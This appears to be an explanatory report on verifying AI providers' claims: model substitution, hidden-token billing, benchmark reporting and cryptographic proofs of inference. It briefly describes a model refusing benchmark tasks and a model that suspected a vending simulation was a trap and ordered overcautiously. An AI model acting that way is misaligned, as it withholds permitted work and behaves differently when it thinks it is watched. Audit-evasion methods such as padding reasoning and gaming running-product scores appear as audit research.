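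The assumption that the reseller decides separately where to send each question also matters. KBF packs up to ten questions into each request, and a single model answers all of them, so 300 questions may give the auditor only about 30 chances to reach the substitute. In simulations by Fang and colleagues with two rounds of questions, detection reached 95 percent only when the reseller diverted at least 15 to 34 percent of requests to a budget model, depending on the models involved. For substitutes closer in quality to the real model, the range was 22 to 55 percent. If a reseller diverted only certain kinds of request, such as long legal documents, questions about boiling points would not reveal it.

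### What audits of unofficial resellers found

Some people buy access to closed models from unofficial resellers, which may be cheaper than the labs or available in countries the labs do not serve. Fang and colleagues used KBF to test 28 endpoints on six such platforms and found seven inconsistent with the advertised model. If all 28 had served the advertised models, a test with a 5 percent error rate would have flagged one or two. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, so the evidence against the other five is stronger. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models, which were the most expensive in the sample.

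Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with deliberate substitution, but the test can't show why an endpoint's answers differ.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them in detail. The audit used a tool called LLMmap, which sends a few fixed questions to an endpoint and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and another reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

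Four of the 11 don't look like cost-cutting, because they matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller might make such a swap for convenience, but LLMmap could also have been wrong. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time. When Fang and colleagues tested it on a wider set of models, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16.

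A customer might not notice a substitution in ordinary use. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6 percent. The gap was much larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 percent.

An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still give far worse answers. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 percent on a set of medical exam questions, but the versions from all three resellers scored about 37 percent. LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers could not determine the cause, but a hospital that relied on the identity check alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

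Zhang and colleagues warn against applying their results to the 14 resellers they did not audit. The results are even weaker evidence about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because both audits used official endpoints as the baseline and did not test whether those endpoints served the models the labs claimed.

### When the lab's own endpoint is the reference

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model's published files and compare the results with what a provider serves. With a closed model, most outsiders can query only a copy run by the lab or its official partners. If a lab announced a powerful new model but served a smaller one under that name from the first day, an auditor would record the smaller model's answers as the reference. A reseller that forwarded requests to the lab would match those answers, and every test would identify the model as genuine.

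Outsiders can still detect changes after the first day by saving an endpoint's answers and asking the same questions later. Fang and colleagues did this with 11 endpoints after about six months, and ten still matched their original answers. The exception was GLM-5, served by its developer, Z.AI. Its mismatch rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. The test clearly showed a change, but not whether Z.AI had updated the model, compressed it or altered its settings.

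Users sometimes notice such changes before the lab understands them. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three bugs in its systems. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16 percent of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand, and acknowledged that its evaluations had not picked up what users were reporting. Users were right that the answers were worse, but they had to take the company's word for the cause. Goldman mentions another wave of complaints in 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code.

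A company that depends on a closed model can check for changes by writing a private set of questions from its own work, saving the answers when it starts using the model, and repeating the questions regularly. This will often show that something has changed and roughly when, which gives the company grounds to ask the lab for an explanation. To confirm that the lab served the promised model from the start, the company needs the lab's cooperation, for example through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running.

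## Checking the bill for reasoning no customer can read

Even when the right model answers, customers have to trust the provider's count of the hidden reasoning tokens. Customers who have the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can recount the visible answer, but they don't have the reasoning text to count. Some labs return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, but this doesn't help because the provider also makes that copy and could encrypt padding along with the real text.

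Suppose a model writes 6,000 hidden tokens and 800 visible ones, all billed at $10 per million. The correct bill is 6.8 cents. If the provider overstates the hidden tokens by 20 percent, the extra 1,200 tokens add 1.2 cents, or about 18 percent, to the bill. Over a million such requests, a company would overpay by $12,000. A single job can also be large. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a run of OpenAI's o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

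### How a provider could inflate the count

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how a dishonest provider could overcharge without failing an audit. The crudest method is to report a higher token count than the real one. A provider can also split the same text into more tokens than the model used. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. A provider could also pad the reasoning with text that costs almost nothing to produce, such as copies of earlier passages.

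Nobody has shown a frontier lab doing any of these things. Hoque and colleagues simulated their attacks and accuse no company.

Some resellers appear to overcharge. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, compared what ten resellers charged for GPT-4o with their published prices and reported token counts. Eight charged the right amount, and two charged 7.6 and 62.8 percent too much. The official endpoint's charges matched exactly. But GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about bills for models that do.

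### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, a tool that estimates the length of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The provider first releases a sample of prompts with the full reasoning and answers. The auditor uses this sample to train a small language model to predict reasoning length, with separate versions for subjects such as mathematics and medicine. A customer can then submit a prompt, the answer and the number of reasoning tokens billed. The auditor flags the number if it is too far from the prediction. Many flags, or a large gap between the total billed and the total predicted, suggest that the provider is inflating its counts.

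The predictions are rough. Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, whose true length they knew. One of the better versions gave these results:

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true length | Error in the total for all answers |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 16.7% |

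A provider that reported 7,200 hidden tokens instead of 6,000 would pass a check with a 33 percent tolerance, even if the prediction were perfect. A tighter tolerance would flag many correctly billed answers. Checking totals is more promising, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A steady 20 percent overcharge would stand out against an error of 5 to 8 percent, though much less clearly against the 17 percent error in medicine.

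Hoque and colleagues fooled PALACE by manipulating the answer and the training sample, both of which the provider supplies. When they had another model write longer versions of the answers, PALACE's estimate of the reasoning tokens rose by 30 percent on average. A provider could then report 30 percent more tokens without looking less honest.

Tampering with the sample worked even better. The researchers began some sample answers with "Think harder" and labeled them with exaggerated lengths. When the phrase later appeared in an answer, the auditor's prediction rose by 247 percent on average. A customer might find that opening odd, but a provider could choose a less conspicuous phrase. An auditor could prevent this tampering by training on data from another source, but the provider could still rewrite its answers.

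### Committing to the hidden text

CoIn, the system designed by Sun and colleagues, makes the provider commit to its hidden text so that an auditor can check samples of it later. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a program chosen by the auditor, it turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
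2. The provider computes a hash for each token, a short code that would change if the embeddings changed. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code remains, and gives that code to the auditor.
3. If a customer doubts the bill, the auditor requests the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, along with the codes needed to recompute the final one. A mismatch means that the data differ from what the provider committed to.
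4. Small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

Recomputing the code catches a provider that bills for more tokens than it committed to, and the neural networks check for padding. The audit starts with 30 percent of the blocks and adds more until the evidence passes or no blocks remain. If the evidence never passes, the customer can ask the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the original reasoning.

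Sun and colleagues report that CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated samples when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning. When the provider forged only 10 percent of the tokens, CoIn detected 40.1 percent. CoIn's network for comparing blocks with the answer also wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine samples, and its network for comparing tokens with their block rejected about 17 percent. A full audit gives the provider several chances to pass, but an honest lab could still have to disclose reasoning it wanted to keep secret.

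CoIn needs the provider's cooperation, which gives a dishonest provider a way around it. The commitment shows that the provider has not changed the text since committing to it, but not that the model wrote the text while answering. The provider can run the auditor's checks in advance and commit only to text that passes.

Hoque and colleagues did this by appending copies of the whole reasoning. They inflated the count by an average of 1,469 percent without being detected, which would turn a $100 bill for reasoning into $1,569. An auditor could reject identical blocks, but adding a few stray tokens to each copy still allowed inflation of 687 percent. These figures come from short reasoning of two to seven blocks, and longer reasoning generally left less room for inflation.

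The auditor can make cheating harder by choosing the neural networks only after the provider has committed. In one test, this cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73 percent to at most 28 percent. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable count needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a chip's signed record that the model produced those tokens.

### Counting tokens when the text is visible

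If customers could read the reasoning, they could spot repeated passages, but a provider could still overcharge them by splitting words into too many tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed an audit to detect this in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and for a closed model the lab would have to grant access to them.

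From the probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write a given text. The excess is the reported count minus this estimate. After each response, the auditor updates a running score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + weight × excess)

The provider fails the audit if the score exceeds 20, which limits the risk of failing an honest provider to at most 5 percent. In simulations with small open-weight models, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 responses.

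Hoque and colleagues evaded this audit by overstating every tenth response by 10,000 tokens and understating the others by 41. Over 1,000 responses, the total rose by 50.85 percent without triggering an alarm. This works because the audit's score is a running product. With a weight of 0.01, for example, nine small understatements each multiply the score by 0.59, shrinking it from 1 to less than 0.009. The large overstatement then multiplies it by 101, which only brings it back to about 0.87.

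A customer could catch this fraud more simply. The figures imply that responses averaged about 1,900 tokens, or perhaps 8,000 characters of English, which is too few to split into nearly 12,000 tokens.

### Whether the tokens were worth paying for

Even a correct count does not show that the tokens were useful. A model may check the same step five times or pursue ideas that lead nowhere, and the provider can still count every token honestly. Sun and colleagues had a language model review genuine blocks of reasoning that their own check had wrongly rejected, and it also classified 36.7 percent of them as unrelated to the answer. Some of those blocks may have been dead ends the reasoning model needed to rule out, so even someone who could read all the reasoning might struggle to tell waste from useful work. Hoque and colleagues treat such "honest over-reasoning" as an efficiency issue outside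 the scope of token audits.

A provider can also deliberately make a model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, gave four open-weight models a hidden instruction to validate the answer from multiple perspectives before responding. Output grew more than tenfold, while average accuracy rose from 77.9 to 79.8 percent. A provider could defend such an instruction as improving quality, but customers wouldn't know they were paying for it.

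To detect this, Chen and colleagues send each of 20 questions twice, once as is and once with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. If the provider has already lengthened the answers, the request adds little. On open-weight models, the test wrongly flagged honest setups less than 2 percent of the time on average.

The test flagged 7 of 15 third-party services selling OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence of cheating. Six of the seven had the lowest score that triggers a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or newer models, while all four services advertising the older GPT-4o-mini scored zero, so the test may have detected a difference between models. Running it on OpenAI's own endpoints would help settle this. The test also covers only visible output.

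Competition may not stop providers from using too much reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider can answer with 70 percent accuracy for 25 cents or 90 percent accuracy for $1. The provider charges 25 percent more than its costs, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. More reasoning raises the provider's profit from 6 cents to 25 cents, but after paying, the customer is only 55 cents better off instead of $1.09. The only competitor can leave the customer at most 38 cents better off, so the provider can choose more reasoning without losing the sale.

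In experiments with small open-weight models, the best possible outcome gave customers and providers up to 19 percent more combined value than the market outcome. That figure depends on the profit margins and the value of accuracy that the researchers assumed. Customers who can set the model's reasoning effort can check their own case by running the same tasks at low and high effort and comparing the extra cost with the number of extra correct answers.

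### Prices that would not reward inflation

Charging by the character would remove the incentive to split words into more tokens. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco and colleagues prove that providers gain nothing from misreporting how they split text only if prices are proportional to the number of characters. If tokens average four characters, a provider could replace a price of $10 per million tokens with $2.50 per million characters and earn the same on average. But customers can't count hidden characters either, and this price would still reward padding.

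A fixed price per answer would remove the reward for every kind of inflation, because extra tokens would only add to the provider's costs. It would also tempt the provider to use too little reasoning or a cheaper model.

*Test-Time Compute Games* proposes an auction to avoid both problems. The customer gives a platform some typical tasks, and each provider bids a price and a level of quality, valued in money. The provider with the largest difference between quality and price wins. The customer pays the value of the winner's quality minus the runner-up's difference.

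In the two-provider example, the winner would bid quality worth $1.40 at a price of 25 cents, a difference of $1.15, and the competitor would offer a difference of 50 cents. The customer would pay 90 cents however many tokens the model used. The winner would do best with less reasoning, and the combined benefit to customer and provider would rise from 80 cents to $1.15. But the customer would be only 50 cents better off, compared with 55 cents under ordinary pricing, so the provider would get more than the whole gain. The auction also requires a platform that can measure quality, which is feasible for code that passes or fails a test but much harder for legal advice.

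## Checking claims about what a model can do

An auction that rewards quality depends on someone measuring it, and so does choosing between models. Labs mostly offer benchmark scores as evidence of quality. Outsiders can check these scores more easily than token counts or hidden reasoning, because they can often buy access to the model, give it similar tasks and judge the results. But a score describes a model in one setup, and changing the setup can change the score a great deal.

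### Reading one score in a launch announcement

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, shortly before the company's expected stock market debut, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether AI can do paid freelance work, compared with 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 for Fable 5.1.

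The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well. Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

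**Who grades the work** can change the score two- or threefold. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale Labs, tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agent gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, while human judges gave them 6.3 and 8.3 percent. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

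Scale Labs runs the human grading for the index. Anthropic's table doesn't name the graders and refers readers to the system card for its methods. A buyer should check the system card before comparing 41.3 percent with scores on the public leaderboard.

**Tools and budget** also affect a model's score. When the Center tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each model had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The Center allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, down from $50, so $150 spent entirely on output would now buy 3.75 million tokens instead of 3 million. The price cut alone could raise the score on projects where Fable 5 used up its budget.

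The **effort** settings favor Anthropic's claim in this case. Anthropic says its scores use each model's highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise, and it labels the Fable 5.2 result "high", which is not that model's highest setting. If the other models did run at their highest settings, Fable 5.2 beat them without using its own.

**The number of attempts** is harder to work out. A model that completes a task 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). All four scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43), so they could come from one attempt at each project or from the best of several.

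With only 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41.3 percent by about six points in either direction. Fable 5.2's lead of 20 points is much too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

**Training data** can include a test's questions and answers, and a model that has seen them may score well from memory. This is a serious problem for public exam-style tests, but less so for freelance projects, because the model has to produce finished files. Still, the projects were real commissions, and the Center has published several briefs alongside the professionals' work, so later models could have learned from those examples.

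**Missing comparisons** are the easiest problem to overlook. Anthropic gives no RLI score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It does show some tests that Fable 5.2 lost, such as one on business workflows, where it scored 51.4 percent and Gemini scored 53.9. But *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other results that Anthropic left out of the launch chart. Fable 5.2 scored 64 percent on PhysicianBench, down from 68 for an earlier Claude model, a drop that Anthropic attributed to noise. On the programming test ProgramBench, it scored 85.6 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 91.2. A hospital might care more about the PhysicianBench result than about most of the results in the launch chart.

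### What other tests add

A score can appear on several websites and still come from a single test. Epoch AI, for example, copies its RLI results from the leaderboards that the Center and Scale maintain. Tests that other people ran are better evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index with a score of 65, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. This ranking supports Anthropic's claim that the model is unusually capable, but not the specific figure of 41.3 percent.

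Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65 percent. They argue that benchmarks can exaggerate practical ability because they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and because labs sometimes train models for the test. Epoch later tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since a model can match a freelancer on two projects in five and still be too unreliable to do a whole job.

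### Picking the best results

A lab can mislead people with accurate scores if it publishes only the best ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

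If all 27 versions had been equally good and chance typically moved each one's rating by 10 points, the top version would have scored about 20 points above its true level on average. Testing many versions is a sensible way to find the one people prefer, but the winner then needs a new round of votes for a fair score. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

An evaluator can avoid this kind of selection by choosing the tests before seeing any results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, did this when it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

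CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so that number was sound. DeepSeek's model did much worse on some tests that the company had not reported, including two whose tasks are not public:

| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
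| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

The scores don't show whether DeepSeek's model learned from public test questions or is just weaker at the skills the private tests measure. CAISI also isn't neutral, since it is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, and it built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't inspect it. But the ARC-AGI-2 tasks came from the ARC Prize Foundation, and the results on those are consistent with the PortBench results.

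Labs don't seem to invent their scores. Epoch AI ran the GPQA benchmark on leading models and found no significant difference from the scores the labs had reported. OpenAI reported 85.7 percent for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5. But Epoch's measurement had a standard error of 2.2 points, so Epoch could easily have missed a lab inflating its score by two or three points.

### One model with two scores

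A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls its tools and memory. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect a result. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, confirms that score with a harness designed around OpenAI's features but reports only 62.7 percent with the standard harness.

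In the standard harness, Astra could remember only what it wrote in visible notes. The other harness saved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features after GPT-5.6 Sol scored low with the standard harness. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

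The higher score is a better guide for customers who will use OpenAI's memory features, while the lower score allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model gets the same minimal setup. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness kept Astra's earlier reasoning available, but Astra still had to solve the games.

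The choice of harness also determines which model comes first. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard harness, well above Astra, but 97.7 percent with its own provider's harness, slightly below Astra. Effort matters much more with the standard harness, where Astra's score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With OpenAI's features, its score never fell below 96.7 percent. ARC Prize could check whether Astra had won without reading its hidden reasoning, which it had no access to.

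Evaluators face a similar choice when Fable 5 refuses a question. They can let Opus 4.8 answer it or count it as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8 percent of tasks went to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 could have solved 60 percent of the refused tasks, counting them all as failures would lower its score by almost five points (0.08 × 60). The lower score would be more useful to a customer who will face the same refusals.

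A model may also do worse because it suspects it is being tested. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5.2 run a simulated vending machine business. According to Mowshowitz, Andon Labs found that the model suspected customer complaints and supplier failures were traps. It ordered cautiously and paid 40 percent more for its stock. Caution explained only part of the poor result, since the model also negotiated badly and struggled with memory. The model might take more risks in a real business, or it might suspect traps there too.

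### What survived of the Mythos claims

Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview received unusually close scrutiny. In April 2026 the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

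Epoch found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which means turning software flaws into working attacks. Epoch put it about seven months ahead of the existing trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. But the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear, because both the number of reported flaws and spending on the search had jumped after Anthropic's initiative began. If people spend five times as much and find four times as many flaws, the increase alone can't show that the new model is better at finding them.

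The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had also run its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. These results support the claim of a real advance, but they do not show that the model finds far more flaws for the same money. The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence either way, because attackers need a motive and an opportunity as well as a capable model.

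### Results that carry their own check

A computer-checked proof needs much less trust than a benchmark score. Whoever writes the proof puts the statement and every step in a formal language, such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The program rejects the proof if it has a gap or an invalid step. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a thousand AI agents wrote the proof, or on what the agents wrote in their hidden reasoning. Anyone who has the file can run the check again.

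People still have to read the formal statement and check that it means what the lab claims. Suppose a lab announces a result about all prime numbers, but the formal statement covers only primes above a million. The checker could correctly accept the proof even though the announcement was wrong. They also have to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but usually far less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

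Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had already proved it, and the new work was to write the proof in a form a computer could check. Checking the finished file can show that the proof is valid, but not that the work took 30 hours or that no person helped.

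OpenAI used the same kind of check for a new result, its solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, published on September 8, 2026. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Mathematicians can confirm the proof without relying on OpenAI's claims about its model, but they would need OpenAI's records to confirm the number of agents and hours.

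Even when a proof is valid, its practical importance can be uncertain. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems.

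The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined whether that attack endangers encryption in use. The panel concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. Other cryptographers can test that conclusion against the published mathematics, even though Anthropic has not released the model.

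Checks on software are weaker. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's account that an engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, using more than 1,000 AI subagents over eight days. Anyone with a copy could quickly test whether it starts on a laptop, but checking whether it is secure would take much longer. The finished program also wouldn't prove that the engineer started with an empty folder.

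### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Mathematicians can accept OpenAI's proof and still disagree about who deserves credit for the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science reports the dispute, as does KDnuggets (2026) in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*

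The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher who had only heard that an approach was promising could direct thousands of agents toward it without seeing any of the unpublished work. Such a hint could save a lot of searching and would be a reason to share some credit. But groups working on a famous problem at the same time often reach similar ideas independently, so OpenAI's agents might have found the method without a hint.

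Buckmaster and Alpöge have since shown that they were doing serious work on the problem. On November 20 they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force. Terence Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026) that the proof also has a computer-checkable version. This separate result can't show what the two mathematicians had found before September or how much of it OpenAI had heard.

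Buckmaster and Alpöge could publish dated drafts to show what they knew and when. OpenAI holds the instructions it gave its agents, the model's training data and the records of who could read Buckmaster's prompts. An outside investigator with access to this material could test the company's denial much better than the public can. But even complete records might not include a conversation in which someone mentioned the method.

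## Proving what was run without revealing the model

Records like OpenAI's instructions to its agents are better evidence if the company can show that it hasn't altered them, which it can do without publishing them. Related methods could let a company prove which model answered a request while keeping the model's weights and hidden reasoning secret. Unlike black-box identity tests, which need only an endpoint's answers, these methods need the provider's cooperation. The computing they require ranges from almost none to dozens of times as much as the work being proved.

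### Commitments

A commitment is a published code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The code is a hash of the file, like the ones CoIn uses to audit token counts, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the company later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor hashes it and compares the two codes. If the file is short, such as a system prompt, outsiders could hash likely guesses until one matched, so the company adds a long random number to the file before hashing and reveals that number only to the auditor.

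A match proves that the company had this exact file when it published the code, but not that it used the file for anything. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, an early commitment to the agents' instructions would have let an investigator rule out later edits, but not the possibility that some instructions had been left out. A company could also commit to several versions of a record and later show only the most flattering one, unless someone limits it to one commitment per record.

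MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests using commitments in a possible agreement between governments. Developers would commit to every version of a model saved during training and register the resulting codes with at least one independent body. Ordinary business records are much weaker evidence. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the best evidence a company can show an auditor today is a log, and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for using AI models, does not log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

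A provider can also commit to all the intermediate values from one run of a model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the checker then asks to see a random sample of those values and the weights involved. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, with about 3.4 MB of data to send. But each check reveals some of the weights, and a random sample can miss a small change.

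### Recomputation

Someone who has the weights can run a request again and compare the results. But the results may not match even if nobody cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

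AI chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of additions, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and that can change all the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

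A checker who demanded identical answers would therefore accuse honest providers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. Each record takes up 258 bytes, and recording adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. The checker then feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass and compares the values. This pass is much faster than generating the answer token by token.

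One test counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28, and the checker allows up to 38. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The tolerance works because the gap between honest and altered runs is wide. The gap is much narrower when the model is compressed from 16 to 8 bits, and Ong and colleagues say they may be able to detect this compression reliably only when both sides use the same setup.

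TOPLOC also has a loophole. A provider can write the answer with a cheap model and then run the expensive model over it once, which produces genuine values even though the expensive model did not choose the words.

Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by checking how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common software then adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

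total = score + temperature × noise

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce it. Suppose the checker calculates a total of 8.31 for "cat" and 8.30 for "dog", and the provider wrote "dog". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with honest runs on several kinds of chip.

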